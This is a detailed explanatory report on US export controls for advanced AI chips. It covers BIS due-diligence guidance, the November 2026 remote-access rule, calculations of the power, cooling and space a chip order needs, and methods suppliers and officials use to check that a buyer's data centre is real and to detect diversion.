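Neither guidance document is a rule. BIS writes in the older one that the document does not change or interpret the EAR, and a supplier does not break the law merely by skipping a site visit. Lawyers still advise clients to take the guidance seriously. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) presents risk-based due diligence as something data centres, their customers and their suppliers are expected to do in return for access to controlled technology.

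The guidance has legal force because many of the EAR's prohibitions depend on "knowledge". One bars a company from proceeding with a transaction when it knows that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. The EAR define knowledge to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. The authorities can infer that awareness from evidence that someone consciously disregarded known facts or deliberately avoided learning others. BIS warns that a seller who proceeds despite a red flag it could not explain risks being found to have had knowledge.

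This matters most when the first shipment is lawful. Until November 2026, an exporter could generally send H100s to a Malaysian-owned company without a licence. If the chips then went on to China, the exporter's liability would often depend on what it knew when it shipped them. An unexplained mismatch shows that the exporter had a specific reason for doubt before shipping, though it does not prove that the exporter knew where the chips would end up. Investigators will want to see what explanation it accepted.

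The EAR set no numerical threshold for "high probability". In the illustrative figures used earlier, a new buyer with a mismatch had a 12.5% chance of being a diverter, which rose to about 53% if the buyer could produce neither a lease nor a power contract. A seller who never asked for those documents could not safely rely on the lower figure, because knowledge can be inferred from a seller's avoidance of the facts.

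BIS calls such avoidance self-blinding. Its example is a company that tells its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. BIS says such a policy would not protect the company and would usually count against it in an enforcement case. For a supplier of AI servers, an equivalent might be deliberately leaving the installation address off its order form or telling engineers not to pass on what they see at a site.

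An employee's knowledge can also count as the company's. To install its own machines, a server maker has to learn about the site's power and cooling. If its sales team knows the size of the order and its installers know the size of the hall, the company will struggle to argue that it didn't know about the mismatch. A chip designer that sells to server makers may know neither size, which gives it a better defence unless it deliberately avoided finding out.

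Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a person who wilfully violates the controls faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. The Act's maximum civil penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction. On the $120 million order that a broker arranged for the Chinese appliance company, that maximum would be $240 million. BIS can also take away a company's right to export.

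A foreign buyer could be added to the BIS Entity List even if it has broken no rule, and exporters would then need a licence to supply it. BIS (2025) gave this warning in a policy statement issued on the same day as the AI chip guidance. The warning covers activity against US national security or foreign policy interests, such as training AI models that could support Chinese military intelligence.

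### The rule of November 2026

BIS's new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the agency's announcement, BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It requires suppliers to get licences for exports to more countries and extends the controls to remote access.

In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS says it chose the five countries, which include Malaysia and Singapore, because they have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting colleagues. The exclusion for American buyers also covers foreign companies whose ultimate parent is in the United States.

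The exclusion therefore depends on where a company is based, not on what it has built. A Malaysian company with a finished data centre needs a licence before it can receive chips there, but an American neocloud with no site in Malaysia does not. A supplier that noticed the missing site would still have to look into it.

Remote access had mostly been outside the controls. As the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. Under the policy statement of May 2025, however, a seller might need a licence if it knew that a cloud provider would train AI models for Chinese companies and that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Few sellers would know that much about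 what their customers' customers plan to do.

The new section 744.24 of the EAR has a simpler trigger. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or another country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and companies elsewhere whose ultimate parent is in any of these places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of computing power, which is roughly the total for 760 H100s.

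The threshold applies to the computing power those customers can use, so it does not measure the size of the building. A very large data centre with few Chinese customers can stay below it, and a facility well under 10 megawatts can exceed it. The law firm Morrison Foerster points out several features that make the limit harder to avoid:

- The total covers data centres that share work over a network as a single system, so an operator can't escape by splitting one customer between two linked sites.
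- A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips needs a licence once it passes the threshold, even if the original sale was lawful.
- Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not take them outside the rule. The EAR exempt some foreign products that contain only a little American technology, but that exemption does not apply here.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use to suggest products, are exempt. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January, so the details may change.

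The new rule's language on due diligence is firmer than that of the May 2025 guidance, in which BIS said companies "should" investigate new customers. According to the rule's summary, chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories "are required to perform robust due diligence on their customers" and must look for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and the other listed places. The summary does not mention power, cooling or floor space.

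The rule also amends the part of the EAR that contains the older list of red flags, so a supplier should check that its copy is current. For example, one entry in the January 2026 version concerns a control category that the new rule abolished, the one for AI model weights (the learned numbers in a trained model).

A supplier who has confirmed that a building is real still has to find out who owns the buyer, because sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence, as BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) adds that data centres which received chips without the proper licence need not stop using them for now. Such a data centre could easily pass an infrastructure check by showing a supplier its working servers, even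 though its last order should have had a licence.

### What licensing adds to the check

Before the November rule, a supplier with doubts about a Malaysian customer decided for itself whether the customer's answers were good enough. The supplier must now apply for a licence unless the customer qualifies for the American exclusion, and an official decides whether to grant the licence. As the applicant, the supplier must still obtain documentary evidence about the transaction, and the EAR prohibit it from misrepresenting or concealing material facts.

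BIS can compare applications from all suppliers, which no single supplier can do. Suppose a buyer leases room for 3,000 chips and orders 3,000 from each of three server makers. Each order fits the space, so no seller has reason to object. BIS would have all three applications and could notice that 9,000 chips were going into a space for 3,000. But this works only if the applications describe the facility and someone compares them. BIS had very few officers in Asia in mid-2025, and it now has to review applications covering five more countries.

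An export licence covers only the transaction described in the application, so it does not protect a supplier that learns the chips are going somewhere else.

Sales of Nvidia's H200 to China offer some evidence of how well the government checks buyers. BIS changed its licensing policy for certain chips in January 2026 (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026) and reviews H200 applications case by case. Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, published in Turkish as *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, that the Commerce Department had approved a company called New Matrix, which had an empty office in an industrial park on the edge of Beijing.

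彭 (2026), a Taiwanese reporter, summarizes the investigation in *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」*. The department had approved New Matrix to build H200s into servers for AI work. At its registered address, wires hung where the lights should have been. The building's directory did not list the company, and the property managers had never seen it in their records. New Matrix was about 17 months old and had almost no online trace of any operations. Chinese corporate records linked its owner to a private equity fund that the United States had put on a trade blacklist in 2024.

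Two analysts speculated to the Times that New Matrix might be a front for a company connected to the fund, but no government has confirmed this. An empty registered office is weaker evidence than an empty data centre, since companies often register at one address and work at another. New Matrix needed somewhere to assemble servers, and it may have a factory, or a contract with one, that the reporters did not find. It also may not have received any chips. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, cites the Times as reporting that Beijing was holding up large imports and that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

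Even so, New Matrix matches several of the warning signs that BIS gave to industry in May 2025. It was founded after October 2022, had little presence online, and gave an address where nobody seemed to work. An exporter who noticed these things would have had to ask about them. The department may also have asked and received good answers, or it may have rushed. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. That general pressure does not establish that officials skipped any step for New Matrix.

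Maginfra, another approved buyer, raised the same kind of doubts as New Matrix. The Times had reported on it in September, and Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes the pair as having empty offices and unknown addresses. A supplier licensed to sell to either company would be unwise to treat the approval as proof that someone had visited. If the supplier learned that the office was empty, it would still have to find out where the servers would be built and who would use them.

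## How much power, cooling and space does an order of AI chips need?

Server makers publish how much power their machines use, so a supplier can estimate what an order needs before asking the buyer anything. The calculation has three steps:

- servers = chips ÷ chips per server
- IT load = servers × power per server
- site power = IT load × overhead factor

IT load is the electric power that the computing equipment draws. A data centre also needs power for cooling and loses some in its transformers and wiring. The overhead factor, or power usage effectiveness (PUE), accounts for these extras and is the site's total power divided by its IT load.

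### Working through 2,400 H100s

One example is the Chinese appliance company's order for 2,400 H100s. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* lists a maximum draw of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for an eight-chip Nvidia H100 server, about as much as three or four electric kettles. These servers run at or near that maximum for as long as they are doing AI work.

The order fills 300 servers, with eight chips per server. Each server draws 10.2 kW, so together they draw about 3 megawatts (MW). With an overhead factor of 1.3, the site needs about 4 MW.

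The servers also need network switches, storage and a few ordinary computers to manage them. In Nvidia's design for a cluster of 127 servers, this equipment adds about 11% to the servers' power. For 2,400 chips, that brings the IT load to 3.4 MW and the site power to 4.4 MW. An inspector visiting the space the broker rented in Malaysia could have asked how much power came with it and compared the answer with 3.4 MW.

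The factor of 1.3 is an assumption, and the right figure depends on the building and the weather. Nvidia notes in its power management guide that a site in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. Malaysia and Singapore are hot all year. The order would need 3.7 MW at an efficient new site with a factor of 1.1, and 5.1 MW at an older site with a factor of 1.5.

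A supplier can often avoid this uncertainty, because colocation contracts usually state the IT power that the tenant has reserved. The right comparison is with the order's IT load of 3.4 MW, because the landlord supplies the extra power for cooling and other overhead. If the supplier used the site requirement of 4.4 MW instead, an honest buyer who had reserved 3.4 MW would appear to be about a quarter short.

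### Newer chips need more power

The table repeats the calculation for three newer products. Site power includes the 11% for other equipment and an overhead factor of 1.3.

| Hardware | Chips | Rated power | Power per chip | Units for 2,400 chips | Power of those units | Site power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server | 8 | 10.2 kW | 1.3 kW | 300 servers | 3.1 MW | 4.4 MW |
| B300 server (Blackwell) | 8 | 14.5 kW | 1.8 kW | 300 servers | 4.4 MW | 6.3 MW |
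| GB300 rack (Blackwell) | 72 | 136 kW | 1.9 kW | 34 racks | 4.6 MW | 6.7 MW |
| Vera Rubin rack | 72 | 227 kW | 3.2 kW | 34 racks | 7.7 MW | 11.1 MW |

The last two products come as complete racks, the metal cabinets that hold servers. The B300 figure is from Nvidia. Lenovo lists 118 kW of liquid-cooled and 18 kW of air-cooled power for its GB300 rack, or 136 kW in total. *Complete NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Power Plant Deployment Guide* (Jackes, 2026) puts the total for the same product at only 120 kW. Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is now in full production. Nvidia rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 227 kW, while GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240 kW.

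2,400 Rubins need about two and a half times as much power as 2,400 H100s. A supplier who assumes that each Rubin takes a bit over a kilowatt, as an H100 does, would badly underestimate the power the order needs and might not notice that the buyer's facility can't supply it.

The table's allowances for other equipment and overhead add 44% to the racks' power, which is close enough for this purpose to the 38% in a commercial design. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* offers 1,152 Rubins, or 16 racks, in a 5 MW package, and the racks account for 3.6 MW of that.

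Other designs can run many more chips on the same power. Nvidia advertises 40,000 Rubins in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per chip with everything included, compared with 4.3 kW in Supermicro's package. The difference comes largely from software that shifts power away from chips that aren't using their full share. Nvidia says this software and a suitable cooling system allow up to 40% more chips within a fixed power limit, though training AI models leaves less spare power than running finished ones. At a site designed this way, the 2,400 Rubins might fit into 6 MW. A buyer who relies on such a design should be able to show it to the supplier.

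### Racks, floors and boxes

Nvidia recommends four H100 servers to a rack, plus two racks of network and management equipment for every 32 servers. The 2,400-chip order would therefore fill 75 server racks and about 20 others. Nvidia's *White Space Infrastructure* recommends racks measuring 80 by 120 centimetres, so 95 racks would cover about 90 square metres. If aisles triple that area, the cluster would take up about as much space as a tennis court.

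That is little space for $120 million of equipment, and the servers take up nearly as much room in their packaging as they do when installed. Nvidia ships each one in its own box, and 300 boxes side by side would cover 250 square metres. A small warehouse could hold the order as easily as a data hall could, so floor area is a poor test of whether the chips can run in a building.

Weight is more useful evidence for the supplier, at least if the declared address is upstairs. A rack with four H100 servers weighs about 680 kg, so the 75 server racks weigh about 51 tonnes. Jackes gives 1.36 tonnes for a GB300 rack, somewhat below the nearly two tons reported for the previous model. The floor has to support these racks, and so does every corridor and lift between the loading dock and the hall. A buyer who plans to put them on the ninth floor of an office block should have a structural engineer's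 report.

The racks in a single cluster also have to stand close together, because Nvidia limits the fast network cables between H100 servers to 50 metres. This makes it hard to build one cluster from spare space in different buildings. Separate small clusters can go wherever there is room, and many rental customers need nothing larger.

### Why total megawatts are not enough

An older data hall may have enough power in total but too little at each rack for AI servers. According to TweakTown's *AI servers of the future*, the average rack in 2020 was rated at about 8.2 kW. A hall with 420 such racks could supply the 3.4 MW that the 2,400-chip order needs, but none of the racks could power even one H100 server, which draws 10.2 kW.

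An operator can usually solve this problem for H100s by installing larger circuits, putting one or two servers in each rack and leaving other positions empty. Nvidia describes this as using more floor space to make up for limited cooling. One server per rack would take 300 server racks instead of 75, and the hall in the example has room for them. The operator would still have to do the electrical work, so the supplier can ask for the contractor's name and a completion date.

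Air cooling limits how many servers an operator can put in one rack. Under Nvidia's guidance, each kilowatt needs about 4.4 cubic metres of air a minute, so a rack of four H100 servers needs about 180. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* advises against putting more than four in a rack because of the heat.

A GB300 rack is much harder to fit into an old hall. It draws as much power as 16 or 17 average racks from 2020, and the operator can't spread out its 72 chips because they work as a single machine. Liquid cooling removes most of its heat, so a hall with only ordinary air conditioning can't run one, however much power the hall has.

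A liquid-cooled rack can run without water pipes from the building. Supermicro offers a unit that stands beside the rack and transfers heat from the liquid to the room's air. The room's cooling still has to remove that heat, so a supplier should ask how many kilowatts of heat the hall can remove at each rack position, as well as whether it has liquid cooling.

Power and cooling needs also depend on the exact product ordered. Nvidia's B300 server has much the same kind of chips as the GB300 rack, but it is cooled by fans and draws 14.5 kW, so it could go into a moderately upgraded older hall. A buyer with such a hall may have planned sensibly if it orders B300 servers, but if it orders GB300 racks, either it has made an expensive mistake or the racks are going somewhere else. Rubin chips also come in eight-chip servers. Nvidia's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* describes a rack of eight of these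 servers that draws about 225 kW, but allows fewer per rack where a site's power is limited.

Backup circuits can make a data hall seem to have more usable power than it does. An H100 server has six power supplies and shuts down if fewer than four are live, so Nvidia wants each rack to have three separate feeds, each able to carry half the load. In its preferred layout, three circuits of 21.8 kW serve a rack that draws 40.8 kW. Adding up the circuits gives 65 kW, which is 60% more than the rack draws.

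Nvidia rates the traditional two-feed power arrangement as unacceptable for these servers because losing one feed would shut them down, but they would still run as long as both feeds worked. A buyer with a two-feed hall may just be accepting more risk than Nvidia would like, so the supplier should not conclude that the hall cannot run the chips.

### Subtracting what is already taken

A data centre's advertised capacity says little about how much room is left for a new order. The supplier needs the free capacity:

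free capacity = live IT capacity − other tenants' reservations − the buyer's earlier orders

Suppose the buyer of 2,400 H100s names a data centre with 8 MW of live IT capacity. The order needs 3.4 MW. Other tenants have reserved 4 MW, and the buyer already has 1,600 H100s there, which take about 2.3 MW with their network equipment. The remaining 1.7 MW is enough for about 1,200 chips, or half the order.

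"Live" excludes power that the site expects to get later. A developer can truthfully announce a 100 MW campus when only 8 MW is connected. The supplier should use the capacity that will be available on the delivery date.

All the power that other tenants have reserved counts as unavailable, even if they aren't using all of it. If a tenant draws only half of what it reserved, the landlord generally can't promise the other half to someone else. Meter readings would therefore overstate the free capacity at this site.

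The buyer's earlier orders include chips that have not yet arrived and chips from other suppliers. A buyer may say it will remove its old H100s to make room. This is reasonable, since newer chips do more work with the same power, but the supplier should ask where the 1,600 removed chips will go, because they are controlled too.

### What the official thresholds mean in chips

BIS doesn't say whether its 10 MW threshold for extra scrutiny means the power of the servers or of the whole site. The wording refers to operating servers, which suggests server power, and 10 MW would then run about 7,800 H100s. If BIS means site power, an overhead factor of 1.3 lowers the number to about 6,000, and including network equipment lowers it further to 5,400. A fair conversion is roughly 6,000 to 8,000 H100s.

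Far fewer Rubins can run on 10 MW. Two of Supermicro's packages, with 2,304 chips in total, would use all of it, and Nvidia's denser design would fit 4,000. Either group would still have far more computing power than the 7,800 H100s, so a threshold in megawatts lets more computing power through unexamined when a buyer's chips are newer.

The threshold in the November 2026 remote-access rule is based on computing power instead, and Morrison Foerster put it at 12,000,000 TPP. Under the EAR, a chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. If the chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts.

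Nvidia advertises 32,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second for a server with eight H100s, or 4,000 trillion per chip. That figure assumes sparsity, which lets the chip skip some of the zeros in a calculation. The EAR use the speed without sparsity, which is half as high, or 2,000 trillion. Multiplying 2,000 by 8 bits gives a TPP of 16,000 per chip, so a total TPP of 12,000,000 equals 750 chips, or about 760 using Nvidia's unrounded speed of 1,979 trillion. These 760 H100s fill 95 servers and draw about 1 MW, or 1.4 MW at the site.

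A supplier who forgot to halve the advertised speed would put the threshold at about 380 H100s. For Rubin, Nvidia publishes the speed without sparsity, 17,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each chip has a TPP of 140,000 and the threshold is 86 chips. One 72-chip rack is below the threshold, but two exceed it and together draw less than half a megawatt.

A 1 MW hall used entirely by Chinese customers would be close to the limit if it were full of H100s, but could exceed it several times over if it were full of Rubins. The supplier therefore needs to know which chips the hall contains as well as how much power they draw.

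### How large a gap is too large?

The inputs are uncertain, so a small shortfall is weak evidence of diversion. The table shows how much the result for 2,400 H100s can vary under reasonable assumptions. The low and high values are judgements about what an ordinary site might have.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network and other equipment | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| Overhead factor | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
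| Site power | 3.5 MW | 4.4 MW | 5.3 MW |

The result can be off by about 20% in either direction, so a buyer with 3.6 MW of site power might be able to run the whole order if the site is efficient. The building's design documents or a year of electricity bills would settle the question.

Power-management software lowers the bottom of the range for Blackwell and Rubin chips. The calculation gives 11.1 MW for 2,400 Rubins, but at Nvidia's advertised 2.5 kW per chip they would need 6 MW, or 54% as much. Nvidia doesn't list the H100 among the products its software supports, but an operator can still lower each H100's power limit, which makes the chip somewhat slower.

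A site with less than half the calculated power is therefore very hard to explain by engineering alone. If the buyer of 2,400 H100s has only 2 MW of free power at its site, no plausible overhead factor makes up the difference. There must be another explanation, such as a second site, a later delivery date or plans to resell some of the chips, each of which the supplier can check. If the site has between half and 80% of the calculated power, the buyer may have a good technical explanation and should be able to give it in detail.

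The supplier can be stricter when it knows the reserved IT power, because the calculation then doesn't need the overhead factor. Under the table's assumptions, 2,400 H100s need 3.2 to 3.5 MW of IT power. A contract for 2.8 MW would call for an explanation, even though it is only 18% below the middle estimate.

These margins also limit what the calculation can detect. A buyer with a 4.4 MW site could order 2,400 chips, install 2,000 and sell the other 400. The site would pass a check before delivery because it could run the whole order. It would then use about a sixth less electricity than expected, which an efficient cooling system could also explain. At $50,000 a chip, the price in the appliance company's order, the missing 400 would be worth $20 million.

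## How can a supplier check that a buyer's facility is real and large enough?

A supplier can work out that 2,400 H100s need about 3.4 MW of IT power, but at first it must rely on the buyer's account of what the site can provide. It can check that account in seven ways, ranging from a form to a count of the installed chips. The table gives rough estimates of the cost and time of each for an order of a few hundred servers, based on judgement rather than published prices.

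| Method | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and attestation | A few hours of staff time | A few days |
| Lease, colocation contract or utility letter | A day of staff time | About a week |
| Direct confirmation from the host or utility | A day or two of staff time | One to three weeks |
| Satellite images and permits | Up to about $2,000 | A day for existing images, weeks for new ones |
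| Site visit before shipment | $5,000–20,000 | One to three weeks to arrange |
| Third-party audit | $20,000–100,000 | One to two months |
| Count of installed chips | $5,000–20,000 each time | One to three days on site |

### Checking the paperwork

A questionnaire gives the supplier answers it can check later. BIS suggests asking for the buyer's line of business, the headquarters of its ultimate parent, and the addresses where it will receive and install the chips. The supplier should also ask how much IT power the buyer has reserved, when that power will be live, and how much of it other equipment already uses. Some false answers are easy to spot, such as a phone number that doesn't match the buyer's stated country.

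An attestation turns the buyer's answers into a signed statement, but ThinkSet's *AI Infrastructure* (2025), an article by an export-control lawyer, warns that people planning diversion will sign as many certificates as a supplier wants. Morgan Lewis advises that signed statements are still necessary but may not be enough to overcome a red flag. An attestation is most useful when the buyer turns out to have lied, because it gives the supplier grounds to cancel later deliveries. BIS says a buyer's refusal to sign may itself be a red flag.

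A colocation contract is better evidence because the buyer has committed money to it. The supplier should look for the reserved power, the start date, the exact room or cage, and the length of the lease, which is easy to overlook. A buyer who means to run $120 million of servers needs the space for years, whereas the broker in the Chinese appliance company's case needed his Malaysian space for only a few weeks. A contract can still mislead if the buyer has forged it or plans to cancel it once the chips arrive.

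If the buyer owns its building, a letter from the electricity company can establish the connection's capacity and whether it is live. The supplier should read the letter closely, because one acknowledging an application for 20 MW can look much like one confirming a 20 MW connection. A colocation tenant usually can't get such a letter, because the landlord is the electricity company's customer.

The supplier can then contact the host or utility directly, using a phone number it found independently of the buyer. This exposes most forgeries and takes little effort. The host may need the buyer's written consent to discuss the contract, so the supplier should collect that consent with the questionnaire. It should also ask the host how many kilowatts the buyer has reserved, not just whether the buyer is a customer.

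A host may have reasons to be unhelpful, since it earns rent from the buyer and the two companies may have the same owner. The supplier should therefore check who owns the host before relying on its answer.

### Looking at the site

Satellite images are most useful for a new, purpose-built data centre. They show whether the building exists, and often whether transformers and cooling equipment are beside it. Planning records give the building's approved size and the applicant's name. For Media Stream AI's supposed site in Salford, the lack of a planning application was one of the clearest signs that something was wrong.

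Overhead images can be months old, though, and a finished shell looks much the same whether or not it has electrical equipment inside. They are almost no help with colocation, because the building is real regardless of what the tenant has rented in it.

An engineer who visits can check the ratings of the circuits, whether they are live, and how much heat the cooling can remove at each rack position. A salesperson on a tour would probably miss most of this. The visit shows that the hall could run the servers on that day, but not that they will ever arrive. A buyer might also show the engineer another tenant's space, so the engineer should ask the host, rather than the buyer, to point out the buyer's cage, and compare it with the plan in the contract.

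BIS accepts an audit by an independent certified auditor in place of a visit by the supplier. An auditor can read documents that a buyer would not want to show a supplier. An auditor who works for several suppliers could also notice if a buyer used the same data hall to justify several orders.

An audit can mislead if the buyer chooses the auditor and decides what to examine. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that a company caught up in the smuggling controversy has announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted chips. Such an audit is much more useful if the auditor starts from the suppliers' sales records, because an audit based on the buyer's own list will miss any chips the buyer left off.

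Counting the installed chips is the only one of the seven methods that tests what happened to the order. The inspector compares the serial numbers on site with those the supplier sold. Suppose the buyer has secretly sold 50 of its 300 servers. An inspector who picks 20 serial numbers at random and asks to see those machines has a 98% chance of picking at least one that is gone. If only three servers are missing, the chance falls to 19%, so small losses call for a full count.

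The inspector should choose the sample of machines on arrival, because a buyer who knew it in advance could make sure those machines were there. Checking labels alone isn't enough, since someone could move the labels to other machines, or remove the chips from a server and leave the labeled case. Software on each server can list the serial numbers of the chips inside.

Even a perfect count is accurate only for the day of the visit. Grunewald and Fist consider one-off manual checks inadequate because smugglers can easily fool inspectors, and they prefer chips that can prove their location. Repeating the count at unpredictable times helps, but a supplier generally has no right to enter a customer's premises after the sale unless the contract grants one. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* recommends that data-centre operators and other infrastructure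 suppliers write contracts that include audit rights, grounds for suspending the deal, and a duty to cooperate with official checks.

### Who should do the checking

The server maker is usually best placed to inspect the site. It knows the size of the order and how much power each machine needs, and it may have to send engineers there anyway. A distributor may know the buyer better, but it often lacks the engineers and will probably deal with the buyer only once or twice.

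Nvidia has the most power to make everyone else check. Grunewald and Fist put its share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%, and they point out that it could refuse to supply partners who don't take precautions. It used this power in November 2026, when it suspended shipments to Southeast Asia. Large orders often involve a three-way negotiation between the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia, so Nvidia can ask those buyers for evidence directly. It could also add up a buyer's orders from different server makers.

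The host can count servers more easily than anyone else because its staff are already in the building. With the buyer's permission, a supplier could tell the host how many servers to expect and ask it to report if fewer arrive or if the servers are later removed.

A lender that takes the servers as security has its own reason to know where they are. It can also see who is paying, and Morrison Foerster advises lenders to watch for payments from companies with no apparent connection to the named end user. Lenders and hosts both face some legal risk because, as Morgan Lewis explains, the EAR's ban on dealing in goods that someone knows to be involved in a violation also covers financing and storing them. But a front company that pays with its hidden customer's money may not need a lender.

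Only the government could compare orders across all chipmakers. Grunewald and Fist propose that companies notify BIS within a month whenever more than 100 controlled chips change owner or location abroad. BIS would then have each order's size and declared address in one database, but someone would still have to find out how much power was available at that address.

### When the seller inspects its own customer

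A seller who inspects a buyer's site loses the sale if the buyer fails the inspection, which on a $120 million order is a strong reason to accept a weak explanation. Personal ties can make this problem worse. Grunewald and Fist cite a smuggler who told The Information that he had obtained thousands of chips from companies like Dell and Supermicro thanks to "strong personal relationships" with their sales staff. At the Senate hearing in December 2026, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies could be trusted with such sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to Hendrix's transcript.

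Nvidia has argued that illicit trade would burden its business rather than benefit it. The argument has some merit, because widespread smuggling can lead the government to restrict whole countries, as it did with Malaysia and Singapore in November 2026. Nvidia bears much of that cost as the dominant seller, while a distributor earning a commission on one order bears almost none of it.

A supplier can reduce the conflict by keeping inspectors separate from the sales team. The inspectors' pay should not depend on sales, and they should be able to stop a shipment without a sales manager's agreement. For the largest orders, the compliance staff could choose an outside auditor and have the buyer pay for it. Grunewald and Fist also recommend that exporters share their checking plans confidentially with BIS, which would review the records periodically. Inspectors have more reason to record problems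 if they know an official may read the file.

Nvidia has made some changes of this kind. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators that the company had appointed a chief compliance officer and a vice president of global intelligence, both new positions, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls. These changes will matter most if the new officers can block a sale that the rest of the company wants.

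### An order of 2,400 chips in three shipments

Suppose a two-year-old, Malaysian-owned neocloud orders 300 servers containing 2,400 H100s from a server maker for $120 million. The buyer says they will go into a colocation hall near Johor Bahru, in southern Malaysia. The server maker splits the order into three shipments and makes each later shipment depend on what happened to the previous one.

| Step | What releases it | What stops it |
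|---|---|---|
| Signing the contract | A parent company outside China and other D:5 countries; a named site; signed customers or a credible plan to find them; a right to inspect | Ownership that the buyer won't disclose; no site; refusal to allow inspections |
| Shipment 1: 600 chips | An export licence; a long-term lease for about 3.4 MW that the host confirms directly; a visit that finds 0.85 MW live | A host that can't confirm the lease; payment from an unexplained third party |
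| Shipment 2: 1,200 chips | A count that finds all 75 delivered servers; another 1.7 MW live | Any missing server that the buyer can't account for |
| Shipment 3: 600 chips | A count that finds all 225 delivered servers; the last 0.85 MW live; evidence that customers are using the earlier chips | Missing servers, or servers that sit unused without a good reason |
| After delivery | A full count within 60 days, then an unannounced one during the next year | There is nothing left to stop |

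The supplier should trace the buyer's ownership before it spends money on checking the site, because a facility of any size would not offset the diversion risk of a parent company in China.

If the buyer's power supply is late, the supplier should delay the shipment rather than end the deal. If only half of the next 1.7 MW is ready, the supplier can send 600 chips instead of 1,200 and deliver the rest when the electricity arrives. A missing server is more serious. The buyer may have sent it away for repair, which the repair company can confirm. If the buyer has no such explanation, the supplier should stop all further shipments and report its findings to BIS. It should also get legal advice before it repairs or updates the remaining servers, because the EAR prohibit servicing goods with knowledge of a violation.

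A buyer who diverts the first shipment gets $30 million worth of servers instead of $120 million. A more patient diverter would install the first two shipments properly and divert the third, when the supplier has no more chips to withhold. That is why the third shipment is smaller than the second. The supplier can still refuse future orders and support, but that won't deter a company that plans to disappear.

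### What Nvidia does now

Nvidia already inspects some customers. In July 2026, *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* (Morales, 2026) relayed a report that the company had sent out field inspectors and phoned customers to check that their businesses were genuine. It then cut its list of authorised customers in Asia. According to the report, Nvidia acted after pressure from Washington.

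On 2 October, Dent (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* that US officials had reportedly highlighted gaps in Nvidia's due diligence. The gaps may predate the July inspections, so the criticism doesn't show that those inspections failed.

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would keep visiting customers' sites after delivery to check that the products were still there. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Nvidia will also require neoclouds based outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, software that verifies the location and identity of their chips. At the time, the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those Nvidia has sold. Earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme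 to become official partners.

Huang told senators that no company can stop smuggling alone, which is probably true. Nvidia can still make sure that someone counts the servers in its largest orders. Outsiders could judge its inspections better if it published how many sites it visits each year and how many fail.

### What the US government can check

BIS can inspect buyers abroad too, but it has few people to do it. Grunewald and Fist counted six export control officers across East, South and Southeast Asia in mid-2025, and these officers are responsible for all kinds of controlled goods. If each made two site visits a week for 40 weeks a year, they would make 480 visits in total. BIS also reportedly had only two in-house Mandarin speakers in May 2024. Chinese law and a US–China agreement further limit what it can investigate inside China.

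Morrison Foerster reports that Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23%, with several million dollars meant for semiconductor enforcement. Grunewald and Fist put the previous budget at $191 million, so the new one would be about $235 million, well below the $313 million that the White House had requested.

More inspectors won't help much if nobody acts on what they find. *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (CBS News, 2026) quotes a source who said that cases "died inside Commerce", and reports that the department's investigators turned to the FBI. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that the Senate committee wants to question Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he declines.

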